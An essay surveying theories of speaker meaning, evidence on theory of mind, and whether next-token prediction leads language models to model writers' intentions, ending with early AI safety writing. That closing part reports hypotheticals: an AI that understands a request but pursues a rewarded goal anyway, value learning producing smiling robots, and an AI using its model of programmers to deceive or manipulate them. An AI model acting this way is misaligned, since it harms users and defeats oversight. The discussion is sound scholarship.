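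Telling somebody something takes more than intending to make them believe it. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder wants the detective to believe that its owner did it, but he hasn't told the detective anything. It also isn't enough for the audience to notice the intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. He still hasn't told her that John is dead, because the head would have convinced her even if she hadn't noticed his intention.

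Grice then compared showing Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X and showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident, but the drawing would do so only if he thought that someone was trying to inform him of something and wasn't just doodling. So to mean something is, roughly, to intend to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. The exam reply works like the drawing. An exam doesn't stop anybody from going out the night before, and the asker gives up on the evening largely because the friend evidently wants them to.

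On this account, a speaker's further plans are not part of what the speaker means. If the friend also hopes that the refusal will shame the asker into studying, the friend doesn't *mean* that the asker should study. Someone trying to predict the rest of the conversation would want to know both what the friend means and what the friend hopes will happen.

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) explained how a hearer could recover the speaker's intention. People talking to each other normally have a common purpose, and each expects the other to serve it by giving enough information but not too much, saying only what they believe and have evidence for, being relevant, and being clear. When someone seems to break one of these maxims, the hearer looks for something the speaker could be thinking that would make the remark cooperative.

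Grice's best example is a reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The reader can infer that the teacher wants to cooperate, because otherwise the teacher wouldn't have written at all. The teacher knows the pupil and so could say more, and also knows that the reader wants more. The teacher must therefore think the pupil is no good at philosophy but not want to write it down. Every step in this reasoning is about what the teacher knows, wants or expects.

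Grice allowed that people may grasp an implicature intuitively, without consciously going through these steps, and required only that an argument could replace the intuition. He admitted that there was a "dull" but adequate explanation for why people follow the maxims, which is that they learned to as children and never lost the habit. He hoped to show that following them was also rational, but wasn't sure he could.

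### Relevance theory

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson think Grice underestimated the gap between what a sentence means and what a speaker means by it. In *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, they point out that "Coffee will be served in the lounge" may be a statement, a request or a guess, and that "now" may mean this second or this year. A hearer has to settle such questions before working out what the speaker is hinting at.

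They contrast two ways of communicating. Bees use a code in which one bee's dance gives the direction and distance of nectar, and the others can decode it without any idea of what the dancer is thinking. When a guest holds up a full glass to show that there's no need to open another bottle, the host has to work out why, because the gesture isn't part of a code. Speech involves both. Grammar and vocabulary are a code, but decoding a sentence only gives the hearer a starting point for working out what the speaker means.

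In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) replace Grice's maxims with the single idea that information is more relevant to someone the more worthwhile conclusions it leads to, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. In their example, Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, rings her host to ask what is for dinner. "We are serving chicken" is more relevant to her than "We are serving meat" because it tells her more. It is also more relevant than being told that either there will be chicken or 7 squared minus 3 isn't 46. That tells her the same thing, since 7 squared minus 3 is 46, but it takes longer to work out.

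Speakers ask for their hearers' attention, and so imply that what they say is worth the effort of understanding it. Hearers can therefore try the interpretations that come to mind most easily and stop at the first one that is relevant enough. If you ask a friend "Are you coming tonight?" and the friend replies with a fact about their timetable, you take the reply as a refusal, because that answers your question and the fact alone would hardly be worth hearing. Hearers also have to consider the speaker's mind, because they can expect only as much relevance as the speaker is able and willing to provide. "I've already written a third of the paper" normally implies that the speaker has written no more than a third, but it wouldn't if the speaker had some reason to hide the rest.

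Sperber and Wilson hold that interpretation is mind-reading throughout. They propose that a specialised mental mechanism does this quickly and unconsciously, without long chains of reasoning like the one about the reference letter. Their reason is that babies communicate before they can talk, and surely don't reason like that. So a machine could meet the argument's requirement without ever spelling out a thought about the speaker.

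### Working it out with numbers

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) gave the theory a mathematical form, now known as the rational speech act model. The listener uses Bayes' rule to infer what the speaker means. The probability that a speaker who says w means r is proportional to P(w|r) × P(r), where P(w|r) is how likely someone who meant r would be to say w, and P(r) is how likely r was beforehand. The speaker favours words that leave the listener with fewer possibilities.

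Suppose someone says of the guests at a party, "Some of them came." Either all of them came or only some did, and the listener starts by thinking these equally likely. The only things the speaker could say are "some" and "all". The calculation goes as follows:

1. A literal listener knows only what the words mean. "Some" is true in both cases, so this listener gives each of them a probability of 1/2. "All" is true in only one, which gets a probability of 1.
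2. The speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then give to the truth. If only some came, "all" is false, so the speaker always says "some". If all came, "some" has a weight of 1/2 and "all" a weight of 1, so the speaker says "some" with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3.
3. The real listener hears "some" and reasons about this speaker. The probability that not all the guests came is (1 × 1/2)/(1 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 3/4.

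The listener's probability that not everyone came has risen from 1/2 to 3/4 without any rule that "some" means "not all". The listener reached this conclusion by considering what the speaker would have said if everyone had come.

The listener's conclusion also depends on what the speaker knows. Suppose there is an even chance that the speaker left early and doesn't know whether everyone came. A speaker who left early can't honestly say "all", so they say "some" whether or not everyone came. If everyone came, the probability of hearing "some" is then 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2/3, and the listener's probability that not everyone came rises only to 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If the speaker definitely left early, it stays at 1/2. A listener who ignored the speaker's beliefs would draw the same conclusion in all three situations.

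Frank and Goodman tested their model with 745 people online. Each person saw three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who means the blue circle can say "circle", which fits nothing else, while "blue" and "square" each fit two objects. A listener who hears "blue" should therefore favour the blue square, with a probability of 3/5 if neither blue object stood out to begin with.

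In the experiment, 206 people bet on which word a speaker would use for an object, and 263 bet on which object a speaker meant by a word. Another 276 bet on the object after learning only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, which measured how much each object stood out. The bets on words correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98. How much an object stood out correlated only weakly with the bets on objects (0.19), but combining it with the speaker's likely word choices raised the correlation to 0.99. The correlation was still 0.87 after Frank and Goodman removed the cases in which the model gave an object a probability of 0 or 1.

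The fit is impressive, but the game is very simple. The speaker can see everything, wants only to be understood and has only a few words to choose from. The listener needs to assume little more about the speaker's mind than that the speaker is sensible. People could also place the same bets out of habit, after hearing descriptions all their lives.

Ordinary conversation is harder to model because the speaker could have said almost anything. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) note that researchers often write the list of alternatives by hand, which limits their models to small sets of examples. Tsvilodub and colleagues had language models generate the alternatives instead. This worked well, although the language models were worse at judging alternatives by theoretical criteria.

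Speakers don't always choose the most informative remark, either. In *The Role of Cognitive Modeling in Achieving Communicative Intentions*, Walker and Rambow describe a group choosing an Indian restaurant for lunch, where one person says, "Listen to Ramesh. He's Indian." Everyone there already knew this. Walker and Rambow suggest that the speaker wanted to bring the fact to mind when it would count as a reason to listen to him. In the 55 natural conversations they analysed, speakers frequently told people things they already knew. Predicting such remarks requires considering what the hearer is attending to as well as what the hearer knows. Such reminders may partly explain why Merrill and colleagues found much more repetition in real text than their theory predicted.

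### Evidence from autism and from a new sign language

If understanding speakers requires a theory of mind, people who have difficulty with theory of mind should also have difficulty understanding speakers. Happé (1993), in *Communicative competence and theory of mind in autism*, tested this prediction of relevance theory. She expected similes to require no theory of mind, because "like" makes the comparison explicit. Metaphors would require the hearer to recognise what the speaker thinks. Irony would require the hearer to recognise what the speaker thinks about a thought. When someone calls a treacherous colleague "a fine friend", the hearer has to recognise the speaker's attitude to the idea that the colleague is a fine friend.

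Happé divided 18 autistic participants, aged 9 to 28, into three groups by their results on false-belief tasks. The easier tasks involve predicting what a person with a mistaken belief will think or do, and the harder ones involve working out what one person believes about another's belief. *Reasoning on Figurative Language* explains that the participants completed sentences by choosing a synonym, a simile or a metaphor from several options. Those who passed the easier false-belief tasks tended to do better on metaphors.

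The groups averaged only six people, so this result was preliminary, and later results are mixed. Norbury gave adapted versions of the tasks to 94 children aged 8 to 15 and measured their knowledge of word meanings. Passing false-belief tasks proved necessary but not sufficient for understanding metaphors. O'Shea, Cersosimo and Engelhardt (2024), in *Online Metaphor Comprehension in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, cite recent findings that cast doubt on whether autistic people have any trouble with metaphors beyond what their general language ability would explain.

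Oi, Tanaka and Ohoka (2013) report a more direct counterexample in *The Relationship between Comprehension of Figurative Language by Japanese Children*. Japanese autistic children understood metaphors as well as other children, even though they failed the easier kind of false-belief reasoning. They also understood sarcasm and indirect reproaches, which in theory should be harder than metaphors. Oi and colleagues suspected that these forms were so conventional in Japanese that the children could understand them without thinking about the speaker. *Opening New Worlds of Meaning*, a review, similarly reports that some autistic people are close to typical at taking "some" to mean "not all" but have marked difficulty with irony, which depends more on the speaker's attitude and the wider context.

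The evidence from autism gives some support to the idea that irony requires thinking about minds, but much less to the idea that all interpretation does. It can't settle the question by itself, because autistic people differ from others in more than one way and their difficulties with language vary widely.

Studies of children show that language and false-belief understanding develop together, and suggest that language may come first. In *Language and Theory of Mind*, Milligan, Astington and Dack (2007) combined 104 studies of 8,891 children under seven and found a moderate to large relationship between the two abilities, which remained after they allowed for age. Early language ability predicted later success on false-belief tasks more strongly than the reverse.

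Deaf people in Nicaragua provide unusual evidence about this, because they had no common sign language until the late 1970s, when new schools brought deaf children together and they began to create one. *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) studied adults who had learned an early form of this language as children, and younger people who had learned a richer form. The adults used few signs for mental states and did badly on a false-belief task that involved very little language. Over the two years of the study, those whose language developed also got better at the task.

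These adults had been talking to one another for years with little apparent grasp of false belief, which is a problem for the view that all communication depends on understanding false belief. But their social experience hadn't been enough to teach them about it, and richer language seems to have helped. This mildly supports the idea that a system could learn about minds from language, although the signers already had lives among other people and could apply what they learned there.

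### Communication without mind-reading

Some philosophers and linguists think that the argument is wrong about human communication in general, and they disagree with it at different points.

Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone think the gap between words and meaning is smaller than it looks. Harris describes their view in *Intentionalism versus The New Conventionalism*: previously unnoticed linguistic conventions explain much of what followers of Grice attribute to reasoning about intentions. Simons (2016) replies in *Convention, Intention, and the Conversational Record* that the way children acquire language suggests communicative intentions are more basic than conventions.

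Ruth Millikan rejects the premise that hearers understand speakers by inferring their intentions. She thinks understanding speech is more like perception. If you hear someone say that it's raining, you learn about the rain, much as you would by hearing it on the roof, and you needn't think about the speaker. She also holds that believing what people tell you is a convention. The philosopher Pierre Jacob objects that she underestimates how far the interests of speakers and hearers can diverge. We often understand people, such as salesmen, without believing them, so understanding can't simply consist in coming to believe what we hear.

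Christopher Gauker rejects the same premise in *Situated Inference versus Conversational Implicature* (2001). In one of Grice's examples, a driver says that he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. Grice thought the driver would infer that the passer-by believes the garage may be open. Gauker answers that the driver can skip this step. He needs petrol, garages sell petrol and there is one round the corner, so he goes there.

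Richard Breheny's *Communication and Folk Psychology* (2006) starts from the fact that children under four communicate well, although they seem to lack the concepts that Grice's account requires. He proposes a simpler account on which basic communication doesn't involve attributing attitudes to anyone, so hearers don't have to infer intentions. More sophisticated exchanges may still involve mind-reading.

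In *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, Moore accepts that hearers recognise intentions but denies that this takes a rich model of a mind. He argues that there are "minimally Gricean acts", which have the structure Grice described but don't require a concept of belief or complex inferences about what others are doing. If he is right, communication could help children acquire a theory of mind instead of depending on one, which would fit the results from Nicaragua.

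Wallis (2024), in *LLMs and the Human Condition*, takes the case against mind-reading furthest. He discusses a real conversation in which a child says he is hungry and his mother asks whether he has done a good job of his geography homework. They go on to discuss the capital of Brazil, and for several turns nothing she says relates to food, yet everybody can follow what both of them want. Wallis thinks this is because we know the practices of asking for food and checking homework, and how each usually goes. The child only needs to recognise which practice is under way and play his part, just as a sheepdog can anticipate sheep without any theory of what they think. He also thinks that most of what people write down describes practices, and that these are what a language model learns.

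Turning down an invitation is a practice too. Someone gives an excuse, the other person sympathises, and one of them suggests another day. A hearer who knew this routine could deal with most excuses without thinking about anyone's beliefs. Gauker's driver can also manage without doing so, as long as the passer-by is right. Mistaken speakers are harder to account for. Suppose the driver knows that the garage shut down last month. The reply then gives him no way to get petrol, but he still understands that the passer-by was trying to help and doesn't know about the closure. It's hard to explain how he understands this unless he considers what the passer-by believes. The same is true of the friend who hasn't heard that the exam is off.

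The dissenters are probably right about a large part of everyday talk, and Grice accepted that habit explains a lot. But some exchanges seem to depend on what a speaker believes, and an ideal predictor would have to predict those correctly too.

### From hearers to text predictors

Whatever human hearers do, writers have intentions, and these affect what they write. Let z be the writer's state: what the writer believes, wants and is trying to do. Then

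P(next | context) = sum over z of P(next | z, context) × P(z | context)

The probability of the next token is the average of its probability under each possible state z of the writer, weighted by how likely that state is given the text so far. This relationship follows from the rules of probability and would hold if z were any other variable. Inferring z is useful only if different values of z lead to different text.

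Suppose someone has answered an invitation with "I have an exam tomorrow" and is still typing. The writer is equally likely to be refusing or agreeing to come for just an hour, and the next word will be "sorry" or "but". In this invented example, someone who is refusing writes "sorry" nine times out of ten, and someone who is coming writes it one time in ten. Without any clue to the intent, the probability of "sorry" is 1/2 × 9/10 + 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/2, so a predictor's log loss is one bit for either word.

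Now suppose that earlier messages make it clear that the writer is refusing. The probability of "sorry" rises to 9/10. The word costs 0.15 bits when it comes, and "but" costs 3.32 bits on the rare occasions when that comes instead, which gives an average of 0.47. If the earlier messages only make a refusal 80% likely, the probability of "sorry" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the saving is much smaller:

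| What the predictor can tell about the intent | Probability of "sorry" | Average bits | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 80% sure of a refusal | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Certain of a refusal | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

If the whole conversation has 200 tokens at 3 bits per token, the total is 600 bits. Knowing the intent at this point reduces that total by less than a thousandth.

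But an intent usually affects more than one word. Suppose the conversation contains ten choices like this one, all depending on the same intent. A predictor that treats both possible intents as equally likely every time needs 10 bits for the ten choices, and one that is given the intent at the start needs 4.7. A predictor that isn't given the intent but revises its estimate after each choice needs at most one bit more than that, or 5.7, because the answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit of information. Inferring the intent along the way therefore saves at least 4.3 bits. This is only about 0.7% of the total, but it is most of the 5.3 bits saved by being given the intent at the start.

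The equation doesn't show that a predictor must contain anything corresponding to z. A model could obtain part of the saving by learning that "sorry" often follows an excuse when "exhausted" appeared earlier, and a model that had learned Wallis's practices might obtain most of it. Bonard argues cautiously in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* that a system whose only initial goal is to complete text might acquire the intermediate goal of inferring what writers intend, perhaps because that is the easiest way to complete it. Bonard doesn't claim that this has happened, only that the training task alone doesn't rule it out.

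### Language models as models of agents

The computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models sometimes form approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text they are predicting. He also argued that these representations affect what the models write, much as a person's intentions affect what the person writes.

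Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, and a third believe a different set, B. The rest believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each article has a single author and consists of ten propositions that the author believes. He generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labels showing who wrote each one.

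Most of the articles the network generated were coherent, even though the encyclopedia as a whole is not. Of these generated articles, 31% were consistent with an A author and 33% with a B author, while 36% could only have come from someone who believed both sets. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a property out of a network's internal activations, identified the type of author from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, 89% of what it produced was A-type.

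The 98% may be about as good as possible. If each token is one proposition, and A and B are the same size and don't overlap, an author who believes everything will state five propositions from the same set one time in sixteen, and so look like an A or B author. Even a perfect observer would then be wrong about 2% of the time.

However, the encyclopedia makes the task unusually easy. On the same assumptions, recognising an A author halves the number of propositions that could come next, which saves one bit on every proposition. In the exam conversation, the possible saving was about half a bit in a few places. The encyclopedia's authors also have beliefs but no purposes. They recite facts at random and never hint at anything, so the experiment shows that prediction can teach a network to identify a type of writer but provides little evidence about refusals and evasions.

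Andreas relied on other people's experiments for evidence about real models. In one, models answered questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. They answered about 38% truthfully after an ordinary introduction, 58% when the introduction attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and under 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. The introductions gave no information about the questions, so the models were apparently adjusting to the sort of person who would be answering.

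Andreas qualified this argument. He wrote that a language model as a whole isn't an agent with its own communicative intent, since one sample may contradict the next. The experiments he surveyed had found narrow representations useful for particular tasks, and nothing like a general model of a person. GPT-3 could still continue "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" with the claim that she always made it for the narrator in childhood. This is grammatical, but nobody with coherent memories would write it.

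Andreas also gave reasons why training might fail to produce better models of writers. Training text has no labels for what its authors intended, and researchers who tried to make programs learn grammar without labels had found that the programs often settled on the wrong structure. A few dozen labelled examples had helped a great deal there, so he suggested labelling some documents with their authors' beliefs and goals. Models at the time could also take in only a few thousand tokens at once, far too few to describe everything a person believes and wants, and they did a fixed amount of computation for each token, whereas planning may take an unlimited amount. Both limits matter less now that models can read much longer texts and write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer. All the experiments were in English, and Andreas expected models to be worse at inferring what writers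 think, or unable to do it at all, in languages with less training text.

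## What researchers wrote and found before GPT

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers who wanted computers to understand what people meant usually tried to write the necessary knowledge into the program themselves. Few expected a program to learn it from ordinary text by predicting what came next.

### Writing the knowledge by hand

Roger Schank, a computer scientist, and Robert Abelson, a psychologist, set out the best-known version of this approach in a 1977 book. They proposed giving programs scripts, which are lists of what normally happens in a familiar situation. In the restaurant script, a customer comes in, orders, eats, pays and leaves. From a story in which someone orders a hamburger and leaves a large tip, a program can use the script to infer that the person ate the hamburger. For less routine situations, Schank and Abelson wanted programs to reason about goals and plans. In one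 of their examples, Willa is hungry and picks up the Michelin Guide. No script links hunger with picking up a book, but a program can still connect them if it has the information that hungry people want food, that restaurants serve it and that the guide lists restaurants. Searle aimed his Chinese room argument at such programs.

James Allen and Raymond Perrault applied the same idea to conversation in 1980. They wrote a program to play the clerk at a railway station's information desk, and assumed that anyone who asked a question had a plan, such as boarding or meeting a train. If a passenger asks when the Montreal train leaves, they probably want to board it and may not know where to go, so the clerk gives both the time and the gate. The program could also handle "The 3:15 train to Windsor?", which has no verb and doesn't specify what the passenger wants to know.

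This program is much closer to Grice's account of a hearer than next-word prediction is, and a programmer could inspect every step. It worked because people at a station information desk want very few things. For a program like this to interpret "I have an exam tomorrow" as a refusal, someone would have to program in the facts that people study the night before an exam and that they often decline invitations by giving a reason. They would then have to add similar facts for other excuses, such as meeting a mother's train, a sick child or an early flight.

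Warren Teitelman had a more modest aim. He wrote DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", to guess what programmers meant when they typed something invalid. According to the entry *DWIM* in a dictionary of hackers' slang, he wrote it to fix his own typing errors, and it often miscorrected other people's. Some of those people said the letters stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine".

### Four predictions

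Later writers made several predictions about machines and meaning that are easy to confuse now that chat assistants exist:

1. Predicting text perfectly would require understanding it.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI would understand what people mean, whatever method its developers had used.
3. Training systems to predict text would be the practical way to get there.
4. It would happen soon.

A person could believe any of these without the others. Mahoney argued in 1999 that a perfect predictor could pass the imitation game, but he didn't claim that work on compression would lead to AI. Someone else might have been sure that a superintelligent machine would understand us, but expected it to come from logic or robotics in a hundred years.

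Old documents are good evidence of what their writers expected but poor evidence of how well anyone could have foreseen what happened. A person searching them today already knows the outcome, so they will find a sentence from 2011 that came true and miss equally confident sentences about methods that came to nothing. Five correct predictions would be impressive out of ten but not out of a thousand, and a search for correct predictions finds the same five either way. Writers also seldom gave a date or a probability, so many of their statements would look just as good if the first capable chatbot had arrived in 2060.

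### A network that predicted characters

Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011) observed in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* that a program can compress text well by learning vocabulary, grammar and shallow associations, such as that "milk" often comes soon after "cow". They wrote that beyond a certain point, any improvement "must result from a deeper understanding of the text's meaning". They gave this as a speculative reason to work on text prediction, after two practical ones: compressing files and helping people with physical disabilities use computers.

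Their network read one character at a time. After each one, it updated 1,500 numbers that served as its memory of the text so far, and used them to predict the next character. It had 4.9 million weights, and training took about five days on eight graphics processors. The researchers trained separate copies on Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and machine learning papers, using about 100 million characters of each.

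On Wikipedia, the network's loss was 1.60 bits per character. This was better than the 1.66 of a leading statistical method, the sequence memoizer, but worse than the 1.51 of PAQ, a compression program that Mahoney had developed. But the network had learned a rule about citations that the other two programs had not. When the researchers gave it "(ABC et al", a citation of a made-up author, it continued with a year and a closing bracket, as in "(ABC et al., 2003)". Without the opening bracket, it wrote "ABC et al. (2003b)". The other two programs relied on finding exact matches for earlier text, and the opening bracket made no difference to their predictions. Loss measures how much a program has learned in total, so the program with the lowest loss can still lack a rule that a program with a higher loss has learned.

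In another test, the researchers took 500 stretches of eleven words from *Anna Karenina* and scrambled the middle seven. Seven words can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so a random guess would be right about once in 5,000 times. The network rated the correct order as the most probable 34% of the time, and the sequence memoizer did so 27% of the time. This is a striking result for a program that had to learn what a word was, although grammar alone rules out most of the wrong orders.

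The model's writing showed no sign that it could follow what anyone wanted. Given "The meaning of life is", it continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" and soon moved on to street forests and Jewish cities, and this was the researchers' favourite of several attempts. Asked to continue a list that began with England, Spain, France and Germany, it added "and Massachusetts". It had apparently recognised a list of places, but a person would have had no reason to put Massachusetts in a list of European countries.

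Sutskever and colleagues thought that a far bigger network, with billions of connections, might do better by brute force alone. Training on ten times as much Wikipedia text had lowered their own network's loss only from 1.60 to 1.55, which suggested to them that a network of that size had already learned most of what it could. They didn't say when the bigger network might be built or predict that it would understand people. Their paper is clear evidence that they thought very good prediction would need understanding, but weaker evidence that they saw training on text as the way to achieve it.

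### Guessing the last word of a passage

If better prediction eventually requires understanding, one way to measure progress is to test models only on words that are hard to predict without it. Denis Paperno and colleagues did this in 2016 with a test called LAMBADA. They collected passages from novels and kept only those whose last word people could guess after reading the whole passage but not after reading the last sentence alone. In an invented example, two brothers argue about whether to sell their father's boat, and the passage ends "He sighed and agreed to keep the". Many words could complete that sentence, but a reader who has followed the argument will say "boat".

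None of the standard language models the researchers tested got even 1% of the words right. Choosing at random among the capitalised words in each passage would have scored about 7%, since the answer was often a character's name. The models had learned which words usually follow which, and the researchers had removed the passages where this was enough to predict the word.

A year later, Zewei Chu and colleagues reached 49% by treating LAMBADA as a reading exercise in which the answer had to be a word from the passage. That restriction rules out nearly every wrong answer, so much of the improvement may have come from knowing how the test worked. Without that restriction, GPT-3 got 76% right in 2020, or 86% if its developers first showed it some completed passages. These contained no information about the new passages, but they showed that the answer was a single word that finished the sentence.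 Some of GPT-3's errors without these examples had therefore come from the unclear answer format rather than a failure to follow the story.

From the early scores, it was reasonable in 2016 to conclude that language models couldn't follow a story, but wrong to conclude that training on next-word prediction would never produce one that could. A high score doesn't show that a model has inferred anybody's purpose, either. The brothers' boat, for example, is easy to guess because the passage keeps mentioning it.

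### The sentiment neuron

An experiment at OpenAI came closer to finding a writer's state of mind inside a model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They gave it no information about which reviews were favourable. The reviews contained 38 billion characters, and training took a month on four graphics processors.

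The network's memory consisted of 4,096 numbers, or units. After training the network, the researchers gave it sentences from film reviews and trained a simple classifier to decide from the units whether each sentence was positive or negative. On a standard collection, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the classifier was right 91.8% of the time. The previous record was 90.2%, which other researchers had achieved by combining 30 models. The classifier matched one earlier system after seeing 11 labelled examples and the record holder after seeing 232, while both of those systems had used 6,920.

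The researchers found that the classifier relied heavily on a single unit. On longer film reviews from the website IMDB, this unit alone classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. The researchers could also use the unit for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. With the unit fixed at a positive value, the network wrote reviews such as one that began "Best hammock ever!" With a negative value, it wrote a complaint that a package had arrived blank and was a waste of money. The control wasn't perfect, as one review written with the negative value began "Great little item."

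OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), reported that the team was "very surprised" that predicting characters had led the network to discover the concept of sentiment. The team had chosen product reviews in the hope of getting a good representation of sentiment, but hadn't expected one that people could read so easily. Sutskever, who was on the team, had argued six years earlier that very good prediction requires a deeper understanding of a text, but he evidently hadn't foreseen what a real network would learn, or when.

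It makes sense in hindsight that the network learned sentiment, because whether a reviewer liked the product affects word choice throughout the review. That makes it an unusually useful part of the writer's state to infer when predicting the text. A friend's wish to get out of an invitation affects far less text. Sentiment is also different from communicative intent. Of two reviewers who hate the same kettle, one may want a refund and the other may want to make people laugh, and a unit that tracks sentiment wouldn't distinguish between them.

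The representation worked less well on kinds of text it had not been trained on. On almost 600,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, the classifier was right 95.22% of the time, while a much simpler program that looked for common short phrases was right 95.64% of the time. Radford and colleagues noted that product reviews contain little about hospitality or atmosphere, and that the network seemed to rely mostly on the last few sentences of a long review. The network was also worse than existing systems at judging whether two sentences meant the same thing.

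In 2019 Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest tested whether the sentiment neuron was as important as it looked. When they removed it, a classifier that used the remaining units did almost as well as before, and in some cases better. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen units did better than one that used only the sentiment neuron. So information about sentiment was spread across the network, and the sentiment neuron was one convenient place to read it. Their result doesn't affect the finding that the network had learned about sentiment from prediction alone.

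OpenAI concluded from the experiment that training large networks to predict what comes next might be a good way to make them learn useful representations. This is much closer than the 2011 paper to forecasting that text prediction would be the practical route. But the team was thinking of systems that could then learn tasks like classifying reviews from a few labelled examples, and described what they had found as "more mysterious than clear".

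### What writers on AI safety expected

People who worried about the dangers of advanced AI mostly assumed that a superintelligent machine could work out what people meant, and asked whether this would make it safe.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device that produces whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be farther from the building's centre. The device could do this by throwing her out. Adding a button for the user to press if they regret the outcome doesn't help, because a burning beam may crush them first. A human rescuer would know without being told that the mother should survive unharmed. Yudkowsky argued that a wish leaves out most of what the person making it cares about.

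One objection is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous could also work out what its user meant. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued that an AI that couldn't tell human pleasure from a compulsory dopamine drip would be too confused about the world to become powerful.

In 2013 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that a genie could know exactly what a wish meant and not care. An AI's picture of the world may include a very accurate picture of what people want, but making that picture more accurate doesn't by itself change what the AI tries to bring about. An AI that takes restaurant bookings might correctly interpret "I have an exam tomorrow" as a no, and still reserve a table for two because its developers rewarded it for filling tables.

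Bensinger added that timing is a problem for programmers who plan to tell an AI to do what they mean and let it work out the details once it is clever enough. They have to give it this goal while it is still too simple to understand the instruction. If they get the goal slightly wrong, the AI may later realise what they meant, but it will have no reason to replace its goal. He also thought that working out the meaning of sentences in general might be thousands of separate problems, and possibly harder than working out what people value.

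Bensinger conceded that a machine that was already very intelligent could predict human behaviour very well, and that treating people as having beliefs and desires might be an efficient way to predict what they say. This concession, made seven years before GPT-3, is a brief version of the argument from communication. He didn't suggest that machines would become very intelligent by predicting what people say.

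Soares (2015) argued in *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report for MIRI, that a system won't care about its makers' intentions just because it understands them. It will act on them only if somebody has built it to. He compared this to people, who know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but still use contraceptives.

Soares considered teaching a system what to value by showing it examples of good and bad outcomes, much as programmers teach a system to recognise cats. If all the good examples contain happy people, the system might conclude that anything human-shaped that claims to be happy is valuable, and manufacture smiling robots. It ought to ask about such gaps in its training, but it might spend two weeks asking about wind patterns and the height of the ground before asking whether brains matter. Soares pointed out that a system with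 a good enough model of people might already have the information to see which question was important. The difficulty would be designing it to use that information correctly. He was thinking of a system that had built its model of the world, including its operator, from observation, so his report is evidence of confidence in advanced AI, not in text prediction.

### Learning psychology from online writing

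Yudkowsky came closer to describing what later happened on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult subjects to which he contributed in the mid-2010s. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* sets out how well an AI might understand a request to cure someone's cancer:

| Level | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| No understanding of intentions | It may propose a plan that removes the cancer and kills the patient, so people have to check for every side effect |
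| Do What You Don't Know I Dislike | It knows that people care about health, so it plans to seal any blood vessels it cuts |
| Do What You Know I Understood | It can tell when its users expect a different result from the one it expects, and warns them |
| Do What I Know I Mean | It has a psychological model of its users and can guess that they want the patient to be healthier |
| Do What I Don't Know I Mean | It notices when some further fact might change its users' minds |
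| Extrapolated volition | It does what people would have asked for if they were as intelligent as it is |

At the level called Do What I Know I Mean, Yudkowsky imagined that the AI could read "a dump of online writing" and build a model of human psychology from it. Language models did later get their knowledge of people from online writing. But his AI is already highly capable before it starts reading, and it learns about people in order to carry out its task. Developers instead began by training systems to predict online writing, and much of the systems' general ability came from that training. The page is therefore good evidence that Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI to be able to learn what people mean from text, but no evidence that he expected anyone to make an advanced AI through text prediction.

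He also saw dangers in climbing the hierarchy. An AI with an accurate model of its programmers could deceive them more easily if something else went wrong. And if it guessed its users' meaning correctly 99% of the time, they might stop checking its plans, even though one in a hundred would still be wrong.

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes how to avoid the first danger by preventing an AI from modelling minds in any detail. Such an AI could still understand materials and machines extremely well. It would be less able to manipulate its programmers, and it couldn't accidentally create a conscious being by simulating a person too closely. Yudkowsky called the restriction "very severe" because it would rule out several obvious ways for the AI to learn what people value, or even what they want from a single command. He evidently agreed with Sperber and Wilson that properly understanding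 an instruction requires modelling the person who gave it.

The restriction would also be hard to enforce. Yudkowsky noted that the AI would need to recognise whenever it was modelling a human being, even as part of modelling something else that people had partly affected. People have affected every sentence in a language model's training data, so a developer could hardly train a good text predictor without encouraging it to model the people who wrote the text.

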